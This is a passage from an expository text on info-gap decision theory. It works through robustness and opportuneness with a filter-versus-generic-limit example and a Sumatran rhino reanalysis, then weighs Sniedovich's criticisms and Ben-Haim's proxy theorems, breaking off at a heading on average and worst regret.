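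Technion's *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020), a set of lecture notes, begins with an example from the 1996 book. An engineer has to design a beam, supported at both ends, with only a rough idea of how the load will be spread along it and no probabilities for the ways the load might differ from that. In such cases, Ben-Haim advises preferring the design that can withstand the largest departure from the expected load. Slides on a vibrating structure from Technion (2025) teach the same strategy of keeping the deflection below its critical value and maximising robustness, rather than minimising the deflection.

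### The parts of an info-gap analysis

The analyst needs a model of the system that gives *loss*(*d*, *u*), the loss from each decision *d* for any value *u* of the uncertain quantity. She also needs a requirement, which here is the largest acceptable loss, *L*. A decision succeeds if *loss*(*d*, *u*) is no greater than *L*.

Finally, she needs to describe how reality may depart from her estimate, *ũ*. She does this with a family of sets, U(*α*), where the number *α* is the horizon of uncertainty. Each set contains all the values of *u* that she allows for at that horizon. The family has to obey two axioms, which slides from Technion (2017) call contraction and nesting:

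contraction: U(0) contains only *ũ*

nesting: if *α* is smaller than *α*′, then U(*α*) lies inside U(*α*′)

Contraction means that at a horizon of zero, the set contains only the estimate. Nesting means that a larger horizon adds possibilities without removing any. The sets are like circles of growing radius around a pin on a map. There is no largest circle, and the analyst doesn't claim to know which ones contain the true value.

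The simplest family allows a fractional error, so *u* lies between (1 − *α*)*ũ* and (1 + *α*)*ũ*. At a horizon of 0.5, the true value may be up to 50% above or below the estimate. The uncertain quantity can also be a function, such as the vibrating structure's load over time. The set then contains every load whose squared difference from the expected load, added up over time, is at most *α*².

With these parts in place, the definition of info-gap robustness is short:

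robustness of *d* = the largest *α* at which *loss*(*d*, *u*) ≤ *L* for every *u* in U(*α*)

To find an option's robustness, the analyst starts with a small horizon and increases it until the worst loss within it reaches *L*. If the option fails even at the estimate, its robustness is zero. The search ends at the first failure, even if the option would succeed almost everywhere beyond it. This is very different from counting the futures in which an option succeeds.

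Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, contrast this procedure with ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes the inputs by chosen amounts and notes how much the output moves. That shows how stable the result is under those changes, but not under larger ones. Other methods cover the full range of each input, but the analyst has to know its limits. In an info-gap analysis, she starts with the result she needs and works out how much error she can tolerate. Ben-Haim argues that a planner must know the worst case to use a worst-case rule such as Wald's maximin, but not to use info-gap robustness, though critics dispute how different the two are.

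### One uncertain quantity

In the running example, keep *v*, the loss from the listed hazard, at 10, and let *u* depart from its estimate of 2 by at most 2*α*. At a horizon of 1, *u* lies between 0 and 4. At a horizon of 3 it lies between 0 and 8, since a loss can't be negative. Under both measures the worst case is the largest *u* in the set, 2 + 2*α*. Putting that value into the two loss formulas gives:

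worst loss under S (the filter) = 4 + 2*α*

worst loss under G (the generic limit) = 7 + *α*

The robustness of each measure is the *α* at which its worst loss equals *L*:

robustness of S = (*L* − 4)/2

robustness of G = *L* − 7

| Largest acceptable loss, *L* | Robustness of S | Largest *u* that S tolerates | Robustness of G | Largest *u* that G tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | fails at the estimate |
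| 7 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 12 |

The best estimates predict a loss of 4 under S. If the operator requires a loss of at most 4, S has zero robustness, because any rise in *u* breaks the requirement. G likewise has zero robustness if the limit is 7. More generally, a requirement equal to the best estimate's prediction leaves no room for unfavourable error.

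She can get more robustness only by accepting a larger loss. Each extra unit of robustness requires accepting 2 more units of loss under S and 1 more under G. On a graph of robustness against *L*, the line for S starts at *L* = 4 and the line for G at *L* = 7, but the line for G is twice as steep, so they cross at *L* = 10. S is more robust below that point and G is more robust above it, so her preference switches from S to G as she relaxes the requirement.

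For linear models like this one, Ben-Haim shows that robustness is the difference between the requirement and the estimated result, divided by the option's sensitivity to error. He also proves that two options' robustness curves cross at positive robustness if and only if the option with the better estimated result is also more sensitive to error. S has the lower estimated loss (4 against 7) and the greater sensitivity (2 against 1), so the two curves cross.

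In that example the uncertain loss is the same for both measures, but curves can also cross because one option's estimate is less reliable than the other's. Ben-Haim (2020) uses this in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* to explain an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportions. When people can win $1,000 by drawing a black ball, most choose the first urn, as if they thought the second held fewer than 51 black balls and therefore more than 49 white ones. Yet most also choose the first urn when the prize is for a white ball.

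Suppose someone estimates the chance of white at 49% for the known urn and 50% for the unknown urn, but thinks the second estimate could be wrong by twice as large a fraction as the first. The curves then cross at a required chance of about 48%, and the known urn is more robust for any lower requirement. This is a reasonable explanation of why people avoid the unknown urn, but the factor of two is an assumption. In his notes, Ben-Haim says only that the factor is greater than one, so anyone using the method for a real decision has to choose its value.

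### Opportuneness

A wrong estimate can also lead to a better outcome than expected, so Ben-Haim defines a second quantity, opportuneness, which is the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which some hoped-for result becomes possible. Unlike robustness, opportuneness is better when it is small, because a small error is then enough to make the good result possible.

If the operator hopes for a loss of 3 or less, *u* would have to fall to 1 under S, so the opportuneness of S is 0.5. G cannot give her that result, because it loses 6 even when *u* is zero. Ben-Haim's *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. S and G tie at a requirement of 10, so by this rule she would choose the filter. Ben-Haim observes that analysts in health and technological safety concentrate mainly on robustness,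 and a measure meant to limit harm will seldom produce large windfalls.

### Why the crossing seems to favour generic measures

At the best estimate, a generic limit usually looks worse than a filter built for a listed hazard, but its loss rises more slowly as unlisted losses grow. When both are true, the curves cross, and the generic limit is more robust if the operator will accept a large enough loss. She doesn't need a probability or an upper limit for *u* to conclude this. Her choice depends instead on *L*, which she may know. It could be the loss that would put her out of business.

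If her estimate of *u* had been 1 or 5 instead of 2, the robustness figures would be different, but the lines would still cross at a requirement of 10, because both measures lose 10 when *u* is 8. With only one uncertain quantity, comparing robustness comes down to comparing break-even points, but this need not hold when there are several.

One weakness of the argument, even in this simple case, is that it favours G only when *L* is above 10. That may suit someone who sets *L* at the threshold for disaster, but an operator with a tighter target of 8 should buy the filter.

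The result also depends on which quantity she treats as uncertain. Suppose she fixes *u* at 2 and lets *v* depart from 10 by at most 10*α*. The robustness of S is then *L* − 4 and that of G is (*L* − 7)/5, so the filter is more robust at every requirement above 4. The generic limit was more robust earlier because all the uncertainty was in *u*, the loss that only the limit reduces. People who recommend generic measures think that this kind of loss is the most uncertain, but they have to argue for this before the analysis begins.

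The result also depends on how well G works. If G removed only a tenth of *u* instead of half, the curves would cross at a requirement of 42 instead of 10. The generic limit would then be the better choice only if the operator were willing to lose more than ten times what she expects to lose under the filter. The calculation so far does not allow for error in the fraction of *u* that G removes.

### The Sumatran rhino

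Conservation biologists have often used info-gap theory, and Technion's list of applications includes recent work on invasive species and on hunting limits for greylag geese. Regan and colleagues applied it to the Sumatran rhino, which by the mid-1980s survived only in a few small populations. In 1987 Maguire and colleagues had used a decision tree to compare ways to save the rhino and found that captive breeding had the highest expected utility. When conservationists tried captive breeding, numbers did not increase, and capturing wild animals substantially harmed at least some populations.

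Regan and colleagues reanalysed a simplified version of the decision, with three options and four possible causes of decline, and assumed that only one cause was the real threat. The table gives the probability of each cause and the chance that the rhinos would survive for 30 years under each option if that cause were the real threat. Regan and colleagues chose the survival figures by judgement, as an illustration.

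| Cause of decline | Probability | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall chance of survival | | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

Captive breeding is clearly the best option on the best estimates. But at a horizon of *α*, every figure in the table may be wrong by a fraction *α*, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. In the worst case for each option, all the survival chances fall by that fraction, and probability shifts towards the cause that the option protects against least. Captive breeding does much worse under this shift because it offers almost no protection against demographic accidents (such as a chance run of deaths in a small group), which are already the most likely cause.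 The new reserve is never outstanding, but its results vary much less from cause to cause.

Regan and colleagues marked overall survival chances of 0.28, 0.12 and 0.07 on their graph as possible requirements. No option meets 0.28 even if all the estimates are right. At 0.12, their formula gives a robustness of about 0.22 for captive breeding and 0.11 for the new reserve, so captive breeding tolerates errors twice as large. At 0.07, the two are almost equally robust, at 0.41. Below that, the reserve is more robust, with 0.55 compared with 0.51 for captive breeding at a requirement of 0.05. Translocation is less robust than the reserve throughout.

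The new reserve resembles a generic measure in that it does some good against every cause, and the curves cross much as they do in the running example. But the reserve is more robust only if the managers would accept a survival chance below about 7%, which few conservationists would be happy with. For any higher requirement that can be met, info-gap analysis selects captive breeding, the option that failed in practice. The figures are illustrative, so they don't show what a full analysis would have recommended in 1987, but they do show that curves can cross at a requirement too low to help someone with ordinary goals.

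Regan and colleagues list several possible reasons why captive breeding failed. The probabilities and utilities may have been wrong, which is the problem their method addresses, or the original analysis may have left out some relevant states of the world. Their own version assumes that the four causes in the table are the only ones, so as *α* grows, probability can move from poaching to demographic accidents but never to a fifth cause.

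### What Ben-Haim offers against surprise

Ben-Haim intends the theory to handle more than errors in a table. In the 2012 essay he argues that surprise is unavoidable wherever people learn. People's behaviour depends on what they know, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow, so no model can predict all of their future behaviour. He takes this idea from the economist George Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. He says analysts encounter the problem when people change what they do in response to new facts, theories or products.

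He still thinks analysts should use the models they have, and quotes John Locke on the foolishness of a man who would sit still and perish because he had no wings to fly. But he thinks they should treat those models as fallible, decide what result they need, and look for the option that still achieves it when the models are badly wrong. He calls a decision robust to the extent that it is "resilient to surprise, immune to ignorance".

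Ben-Haim's main example is the choice between a familiar technology and a new one that promises more but is less well understood. If the old technology reliably meets someone's needs, they should keep it, even though the new one looks better on the best estimate. If it can't meet those needs, they have good reason to try the new one. This is the reversal of preference that occurs when robustness curves cross, and it is why he doesn't offer a general rule in favour of caution or innovation.

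An analysis can allow for a surprise without identifying it. In one of his examples of an info-gap, people rarely know what unusual event will delay a task. A project manager can still allow for the delay by considering longer completion times, just as the operator allows for unlisted hazards by considering larger values of *u*. Both rely on the surprise affecting a quantity already in the model.

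Ben-Haim also claims that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities, though this depends on a condition called the proxy property. But he writes in the 2008 paper that the robustness figure itself "reveals nothing about how wrong the analyst in fact is or could be". At a requirement of 12, for instance, the operator learns that G tolerates unlisted losses of up to 12, six times her estimate. That margin is comfortable if such losses seldom exceed 5, but poor if they often reach 50. Ben-Haim says the analyst must judge whether the robustness is large enough to justify confidence, and here the operator has to make that judgement about *u*, the quantity she knows least about.

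## Does info-gap's robustness measure withstand its critics?

Info-gap theory's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician who published his first paper on it in 2007 while at the University of Melbourne. He argues that its robustness measure is an old rule under a new name, that it covers only the neighbourhood of an estimate, and that its recommendations change when the estimate does. Ben-Haim has replied to parts of this criticism, and has also proved that in some cases the more robust option is more likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are.

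The measure's origins matter little to its users, but its dependence on the estimate and on how the analyst scales the possible errors matters a great deal once more than one quantity is uncertain. Ben-Haim's proof shows that the simplest version of the running example avoids these problems, but the proof doesn't cover the version in which the listed hazard is also uncertain.

### Is it Wald's rule under a new name?

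Ben-Haim's 2006 book presents info-gap theory as "radically different" from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich proved in reply that info-gap theory is a special case of Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst-case result.

The proof turns the info-gap analysis into a game against Nature. The player chooses an option *d* and a horizon *α* together. Nature then chooses a value of *u* from U(*α*) to minimize the player's payoff, which is *α* if the option meets its requirement at that *u* and 0 otherwise.

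If the option meets the requirement everywhere in U(*α*), Nature can do no damage and the player gets *α*. If there is even one value in U(*α*) at which the option fails, Nature chooses it and the player gets nothing. A player who follows Wald's rule will therefore choose the largest *α* at which some option never fails. That *α* is the info-gap robustness of the most robust option:

greatest robustness = max over *d* and *α* of (min over *u* in U(*α*) of the payoff)

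In the running example, with *v* fixed at 10 and a largest acceptable loss of 12, the operator can choose S, the filter, with a horizon of 4. The worst *u* at that horizon is 10, the loss is exactly 12, and her payoff is 4. If she chooses a horizon of 4.1, Nature picks a *u* of 10.2 and her payoff is 0. With G, the generic limit, she can choose a horizon of up to 5, so Wald's rule selects G in this game, as info-gap theory does.

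Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, gives a shorter proof that also covers many other problems. If a problem involves maximising a quantity subject to a condition that must hold for every possible value of an unknown, it can be rewritten as a maximin problem with an infinite penalty for breaking the condition. He calls such problems maximin models "in disguise".

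Ben-Haim answers that a worst-case analysis is useful only when the analyst can identify a meaningful worst case. Scientists dispute the models of long-range climate change, for example, and may be unable to bound the models' errors. Planning for the worst outcome that the laws of science allow would be too cautious to be useful. Info-gap theory is meant for cases in which the largest possible error is unknown or has no limit.

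This doesn't refute the proof. Nature only needs to find the worst *u* within each set U(*α*), not a worst case overall, and the same is true of anyone who calculates info-gap robustness.

But Ben-Haim is right that the two approaches require different information, a point he developed earlier in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011). There he accepts what he calls a "modeller's equivalence". An observer can describe any info-gap choice as an attempt to minimise the worst loss by supposing a suitable horizon of uncertainty, and can do the reverse by supposing a suitable requirement. The person who has to choose may still get different advice from the two methods.

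Suppose the operator is confident that *u* will not exceed 12, and needs to keep her loss to 9 or less. If she minimises her worst loss, she will choose G, whose worst loss is 12, over S, whose worst loss is 14. If she maximises info-gap robustness, she will choose S, which keeps the loss within 9 for any *u* up to 7, whereas G does so only up to 6. Neither G nor S meets her requirement over the whole range, but S meets it in more cases, and choosing by worst loss alone ignores the requirement.

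This disagreement is compatible with Sniedovich's proof because the two methods apply maximin to different quantities. In his game, the payoff is the horizon *α*, not the operator's loss.

### The stability radius

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, also identifies a closer ancestor, the stability radius. This is the shortest distance, in any direction, from a system's normal operating point to a point where the system becomes unstable. Info-gap robustness is the same measure with the estimate in place of the operating point and "meets the requirement" in place of "is stable".

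In *The rise and rise of voodoo decision making*, Sniedovich (2022) dates the stability radius to about 1962 and collects descriptions of it from several fields. In 1987, for example, the mathematician Sanjo Zlobec described it as a measure of how far people can strain an engineering or economic system before it begins to break down. Sniedovich was reviewing Ben-Haim's chapter in a 2019 handbook on deep uncertainty, co-edited by Steven Popper, one of the developers of RDM. He complained that Ben-Haim still disputed the maximin result and did not mention the stability radius.

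The dispute is mostly about originality, and an old measure can still be a good one. Sniedovich himself wrote in 2007 that info-gap theory's flaw is not its use of maximin, since specialists in robust optimisation use the same principle properly. But the history does show what the measure is good at, because engineers use the stability radius to study small disturbances around a known operating point. An operator who has guessed at the losses from hazards she has never listed does not know her starting point in the same way.

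### Local and global robustness

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that info-gap robustness is local. An option is locally robust if it performs acceptably near one estimate, and globally robust if it does so over the whole range of possibilities. He thinks people facing severe uncertainty need global robustness, because their estimate may be badly wrong and nothing in an info-gap model implies that the true value is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it.

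Sniedovich supports this with a second theorem. If *α*\* is the greatest robustness of any available option, then *α*\* stays the same however far the total range of possibilities extends, provided the range contains a set slightly larger than U(*α*\*). The proof is that the search for an option's robustness stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that failure can affect the answer. With *v* at 10 and a requirement of 12, S has a robustness of 4 and G has 5, whether the largest possible *u* is 13 or 13 million.

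Ben-Haim regards this as an advantage because the analyst doesn't have to say how large *u* could be, but Sniedovich sees it as proof that the method ignores severe uncertainty instead of dealing with it. He suggests calling the result "robustness in the neighbourhood of the estimate" so that nobody mistakes it for robustness in general.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the problem. It does no harm in the simplest version of the running example, where losses under both measures rise steadily with *u*. Once S has failed at a value just above 10, it fails at every higher value too, so stopping the search at the first failure misses no successes.

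The operator could also consider a third measure, T, also invented for illustration, which is an automatic shutdown that starts only when trouble is serious. With *v* at 10, the total loss under T is 7 + *u* until *u* passes 6, when the shutdown holds the total at 11. Under a requirement of 12, T fails only when *u* is above 5 and no higher than 6, which is large enough to break the requirement but too small to trigger the shutdown.

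| Measure | Values of *u* at which it meets the requirement | Info-gap robustness | Share of the range 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (filter) | up to 10 | 4 | 10% |
| G (generic limit) | up to 12 | 5 | 12% |
| T (late shutdown) | all except those above 5 and up to 6 | 1.5 | 99% |

Info-gap theory ranks T last because T's only failures are close to the estimate of 2. Yet T is the only one of the three that would protect the operator against a very large unlisted loss, which is the main reason for wanting a shutdown. If *u* could be anything up to 100, T would meet the requirement over nearly the whole range.

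T is still not necessarily the right choice, because if *u* almost never exceeds 10, it is the only one of the three measures that is likely to fail. The operator has to judge whether losses between 5 and 6 are more likely than losses above 12, but info-gap theory gives priority to the nearer values even though she has said nothing about likelihood. A global comparison has its own weakness, since the percentages in the last column depend on where the range ends, as they did when she used an ensemble of futures. In this example, though, T would have the largest share for any upper limit above 13.

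Ben-Haim rejects the charge that his theory is local. He says that every method starts from the analyst's models and that the useful question is how much error in those models an option can tolerate. Greater robustness justifies confidence in the option over a wider area around the models.

This is a good reply for highly robust options. An option that succeeds everywhere within a very large horizon has passed a demanding test, wherever the analyst started. But the operator still has to judge what counts as large, which requires some idea of how far *u* could really go. The reply also doesn't help T, whose low score comes from a narrow gap in its protection and doesn't show how it performs elsewhere.

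### What happens when the estimate changes?

If the analysis explores only the area around an estimate, a different estimate may produce a different choice. Sniedovich demonstrates this with a small investment problem adapted from Ben-Haim's book. An investor divides a budget of 1 between two assets whose future values, *u*₁ and *u*₂, are uncertain. She puts a share *d* into the first asset and needs a return of at least 10. At a horizon of *α*, the true pair of values may lie anywhere within a distance *α* of her estimate (*ũ*₁, *ũ*₂), so the sets are circles. The robustness of a split is then:

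robustness = (*dũ*₁ + (1 − *d*)*ũ*₂ − 10) ÷ √(*d*² + (1 − *d*)²)

The top of the fraction is the margin by which the estimated return exceeds 10, and the bottom is the split's sensitivity to error. An even split has the lowest sensitivity, because it depends least on either asset alone.

The table shows the most robust split for four estimates. Sniedovich works through the first two in detail, and the other two are the ends of a range he plots. The last column, calculated from the same formula, shows how an even split would do.

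| Estimate | Most robust share in the first asset | Its robustness | Robustness of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 14) | 3/5 | 7.21 | 7.07 |
| (20, 20) | 1/2 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| (20, 10) | 1 | 10 | 7.07 |
| (10, 20) | 0 | 10 | 7.07 |

Sniedovich asks why anyone facing severe uncertainty should prefer the 3/5 split, calculated from the estimate (16, 14), to the even split calculated from (20, 20), which is almost twice as robust. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the higher robustness comes from a more optimistic estimate of both assets, not from an even split being twice as safe. For someone who believes the first estimate, switching to an even split would reduce robustness by only about 2%.

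The last two rows illustrate his point much better. An investor who estimates (20, 10) should put everything into the first asset, and one who estimates (10, 20) should put nothing there. If the second investor's estimate is right, the first investor's choice has a robustness of zero. An even split would have scored 7.07 on either estimate. Somebody who can't tell which estimate is better might reasonably prefer the even split, but an info-gap analysis based on either estimate alone would not recommend it.

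Sniedovich also draws the circle of radius 7.21 around the point (16, 14) and observes that it covers a tiny part of the unbounded range of possible values. The analysis does examine only that area, but the 3/5 split succeeds far outside it, returning at least 10 for every pair of values on one side of a straight line, including pairs hundreds of units from the estimate.

Sniedovich's general conclusion is that info-gap theory "cannot have it both ways", because if the estimate is good enough for its neighbourhood to be the right place to look, the uncertainty isn't severe. This leaves out people who have some reason to trust an estimate but can't say how far it may be wrong. An engineer with limited test data is often in this position, and info-gap theory can help her. But she is relying on a belief that small errors are more plausible than large ones, and that belief appears nowhere in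 the mathematics. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis from several estimates, which Sniedovich regards as crucial under severe uncertainty and merely useful elsewhere.

### How should the analyst scale the errors?

Even with a fixed estimate, an analyst who is unsure of several quantities has to decide how fast each may depart from its estimated value as the horizon *α* grows. In the running example, the operator can let *v* vary within *s*ᵥ*α* of 10 and *u* within *s*ᵤ*α* of 2. The scales *s*ᵥ and *s*ᵤ express how uncertain she thinks each quantity is.

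Under both measures, the worst case is the one in which *v* and *u* are both as large as possible. Setting the worst loss equal to her limit of 12 gives:

robustness of S = 8 ÷ (0.1*s*ᵥ + *s*ᵤ)

robustness of G = 10 ÷ (*s*ᵥ + *s*ᵤ)

G is therefore more robust only if *s*ᵤ is more than 3.5 times *s*ᵥ. The next table gives the results for four choices of scale. The figures are comparable only within a row, since each row measures the horizon differently.

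| *s*ᵥ | *s*ᵤ | Meaning | Robustness of S | Robustness of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | both estimates may be wrong by the same fraction | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | both may be wrong by the same amount | 7.27 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.5 | the error in *u* may be 3.5 times as large | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 10 | the error in *u* may be ten times as large | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The first row uses the fractional-error family, and S is much more robust than G. With those scales, S is more robust at every requirement above 4. The operator's estimate of *u* is so small that a given percentage error in it adds little to her loss. For G to be more robust at a requirement of 12, she must think the percentage error in *u* could be more than 17.5 times as large as the one in *v*. If *v* may be off by 10%, for instance, *u* must be uncertain by more than 175%.

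That ratio is a judgement about how uncertain the unlisted hazards are, and the choice between S and G depends entirely on it. Many people would accept it, because *u* stands for everything she failed to list, while *v* comes from a hazard she has studied.

The estimate matters here too. With scales of 1 and 4, G is slightly more robust than S, at 2 to 1.95. If the operator's estimate of *v* were 12 instead of 10, S would have a robustness of 1.90 and G only 1.60. When *u* was the only uncertain quantity, no change in its estimate could reverse the ranking.

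### When the more robust option is more likely to succeed

Ben-Haim's proxy theorems are the strongest argument for his robustness measure. They give conditions under which the measure has the proxy property, meaning that the more robust of two options is at least as likely to meet the requirement. Where the property holds, a decision-maker can maximize the chance of success by choosing the more robust option, without knowing any probabilities.

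The simplest version appears both in the 2008 paper and in Ben-Haim's longer treatment of 2011. It has four main conditions:

- The result depends on a single uncertain number.
- It always moves in the same direction as that number rises. A loss, for example, must never fall as *u* goes up.
- The requirement is one-sided, such as a maximum loss.
- Neither the family of sets U(*α*) nor the true probability distribution of *u* depends on which option is chosen.

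There are also technical conditions, for instance that the sets must expand without sudden jumps.

The running example shows why the theorem works. With *v* fixed at 10 and a requirement of 12, S succeeds when *u* is at most 10 and G succeeds when *u* is at most 12. G therefore succeeds at every value of *u* at which S succeeds, so their success sets are nested. This makes G at least as likely to succeed as S, whatever the probability distribution of *u*.

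As before, the estimate of *u* doesn't affect this ranking, so the criticisms that the robustness measure is local and depends on the estimate don't apply here, though they are very damaging elsewhere.

Ben-Haim's example is an animal looking for food. It has one unit of time left before nightfall and is feeding at a site that reliably yields 1 unit of energy per unit of time. Another site is thought to yield 1.1, but the estimate is poor. Suppose the animal needs 0.9 units of energy to survive the night. If it stays at the reliable site for 0.4 of the time and then moves, it survives as long as the new site yields at least 0.83. If it moves after 0.1 of the time, the new site has to yield at least 0.89. Staying longer lowers the estimated total from 1.09 units to 1.06, but gives the animal at least as good a chance of surviving, whatever the probability distribution of the new site's yield.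 Ben-Haim suggests this could help explain why animals and firms that have faced long competition often seem to settle for a good enough result instead of pursuing the one with the best estimate.

The argument for the generic limit is therefore real but limited, because G does better only when *u* is above 10 and no higher than 12. If *u* never falls in that range, the two measures are equally likely to succeed, even though G is more robust. In 2008 Ben-Haim claimed only that the more robust option is at least as likely to succeed. In 2011 he claimed that it is strictly more likely to, which requires the further assumption that values in that range have some chance of occurring. The operator could have reached the same conclusion by comparing the break-even points of 10 and 12 directly.

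In safety work, it is especially important to check that the probabilities do not depend on the option. An operator's staff may take more risks once they know that a generic limit is in place, just as some drivers speed up when they have better brakes. If this makes large values of *u* more common under G than under S, G could be less likely to succeed despite its higher break-even point.

The late shutdown, T, violates another condition. Its loss rises with *u*, then drops when the shutdown starts. Its success set therefore has a gap, so neither that set nor G's contains the other, and T's low robustness is no evidence that it is less likely to succeed than G.

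### Why two uncertain quantities cause trouble

Once *v* is uncertain as well, the conditions for success at a requirement of 12 become:

S succeeds if 0.1*v* + *u* ≤ 11

G succeeds if *v* + *u* ≤ 22

Each measure succeeds in some cases where the other fails. Only G meets the requirement if *v* is 10 and *u* is 12, and only S does if *v* is 20 and *u* is 8. Suppose there is a 90% chance that both estimates are exactly right, in which case either measure works. If the remaining 10% falls on the first case, G is certain to succeed and S has a 90% chance. If it falls on the second, the figures are reversed. The operator cannot determine which of these situations she is in from any robustness calculation made without information about probabilities.

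Ben-Haim himself concludes in an appendix, using a drawing of two overlapping success sets, that a ranking by robustness does not generally imply a ranking by probability. He also cites Lior Davidovitch, who found in his 2009 Technion doctoral thesis that a proxy theorem needs very strict conditions. Two-sided requirements cause a similar problem. A central bank that wants to keep output from rising too high or falling too low often increases one risk by reducing the other, and Ben-Haim advises policymakers to decide which error matters more. Operators who want to limit losses usually have a one-sided requirement already.

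He handles several uncertain quantities by combining them into one. An investor may be unsure about dozens of assets, but if only the total payoff matters, she can treat the total as her single uncertain number. The operator can try this too, but her combined number is 0.1*v* + *u* if she chooses S and 0.5*v* + 0.5*u* if she chooses G. These have different probability distributions, so the distribution depends on the option she chooses, and the simple theorem no longer applies.

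Ben-Haim has a more general theorem for this situation, which allows the distribution to depend on the option. He proves that, given the other conditions, robustness ranks two options correctly if and only if the family of sets and the distribution are what he calls coherent. Roughly, this means that the option whose combined number is more likely to stay below its break-even point also has more room between that point and the upper end of its set.

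The theorem is correct, but the operator cannot easily use it. The first half of the coherence condition concerns which option's uncertain number is more likely to stay below its break-even point, and Ben-Haim's proof makes clear that staying below that point means succeeding. To check the condition, she would have to know which option is more likely to succeed, which is what she hoped to learn from the theorem.

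He anticipates this difficulty and replies that people and animals can find coherent models by trial and error. Those who happen to use one will succeed more often, and their habits will spread even if they never understand why. This is plausible for an animal that looks for food every day or an investor who makes many trades. It helps someone preparing for a rare disaster much less, because she may get only one trial, and she learns little from a quiet year about whether she scaled the errors correctly.

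A third theorem is more practical. It applies if the uncertain number can be rescaled to have the same distribution under every option, and if the analyst uses that rescaling to build her sets. For normal distributions, she would subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. She doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution, but she must have the right centre and spread for each option.

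Ben-Haim warns in the 2008 paper that the result fails if the analyst uses the wrong spread, and gives a formal example that carries over to the operator's choice. The sets she has used so far are rectangles, which allow *v* and *u* to reach their largest values together. She could use ellipses instead, which allow either quantity to be far from its estimate but not both at once. With scales of 2 for *v* and 4 for *u*, the two families give opposite advice:

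| Shape of the sets | Robustness of S | Robustness of G |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| Ellipses | 2.00 | 2.24 |

If the errors in *v* and *u* are independent and normally distributed around her estimates, with standard deviations of 2 and 4, S has about a 2.3% chance of breaking the requirement and G about 1.3%. (A normal distribution allows negative losses, which make no sense here, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The rectangles therefore rank S above G even though S is more likely to fail, while the ellipses rank them correctly.

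The rectangles can misrank G and S because they judge both by the worst combination of losses. G leaves the operator exposed to half of each loss, while S leaves her exposed almost entirely to *u*. Spreading the exposure helps if the two losses vary independently, because they will seldom both be very large. If they always rise together, spreading it brings no benefit and the rectangles give the correct ranking. With ellipses, G ranks above S once *s*ᵤ is about 1.3 times *s*ᵥ, instead of 3.5 times.

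The shape of the sets therefore contains a judgement about whether losses from the listed hazard and the unlisted ones tend to be large at the same time. The operator might settle this for two familiar hazards by looking at past losses, but she has no such record for *u*. A single event could make both losses large, for example if an intruder gets past the filter and also finds a weakness that nobody knew about.

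## Do different measures of robustness choose the same option?

In the running example, switching from rectangles to ellipses reversed the recommendation, and so did switching between two equally sensible ensembles of futures. An invented example can exaggerate such reversals, but researchers have also compared several methods on the same realistic problem, mostly in climate policy or water supply. In these studies, the recommended plan usually depended on the method, although different methods sometimes agreed on a large part of it.

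### Climate policy with an uncertain threshold

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) used RDM and info-gap theory to compare the same set of greenhouse-gas emissions paths. Lempert helped develop RDM, and Hall had published several papers using info-gap theory, so the team knew both methods well.

Their model of the climate and the world economy was a modified version of an older model, DICE-07, which *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) also used. In the modified version, a system of North Atlantic currents collapses, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere passes some unknown level. Policymakers may learn more about this threshold over time. A draft of the study compared four strategies over 2,662 combinations of values for four uncertain quantities,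 according to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011).

Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". They point out that the methods differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains and losses and use rough information about probabilities. Info-gap analysts choose an estimate before comparing options, whereas RDM analysts can leave judgements about probability until afterwards. Regret counts a missed gain as heavily as an equal loss, but info-gap theory scores the two separately, as opportuneness and robustness.

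Sniedovich's review of the draft is hostile, but one of his objections is hard to answer. He asks why anyone would use a method that examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate when four strategies and 2,662 cases give only 10,648 results, which a computer can easily check in full. He also complains that the draft omitted the function that produced the results, so nobody else could check them.

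Sniedovich also notes that Hall and a co-author wrote in 2009 that values of the uncertain quantity become "increasingly unlikely" as they move away from the estimate. Info-gap theory's mathematics does not include this assumption about likelihood, and he found no mention of it in the 2011 draft.

The draft also stated that neither method strictly ranks options. Sniedovich replies that Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to choose the most robust option for a given requirement, which is a ranking. He is right about the books. This affects how much the comparison can show, because if both methods only summarise trade-offs for people to weigh, some of the similarity between the recommendations may come from those people's judgement.

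### Average regret, worst regret and average welfare

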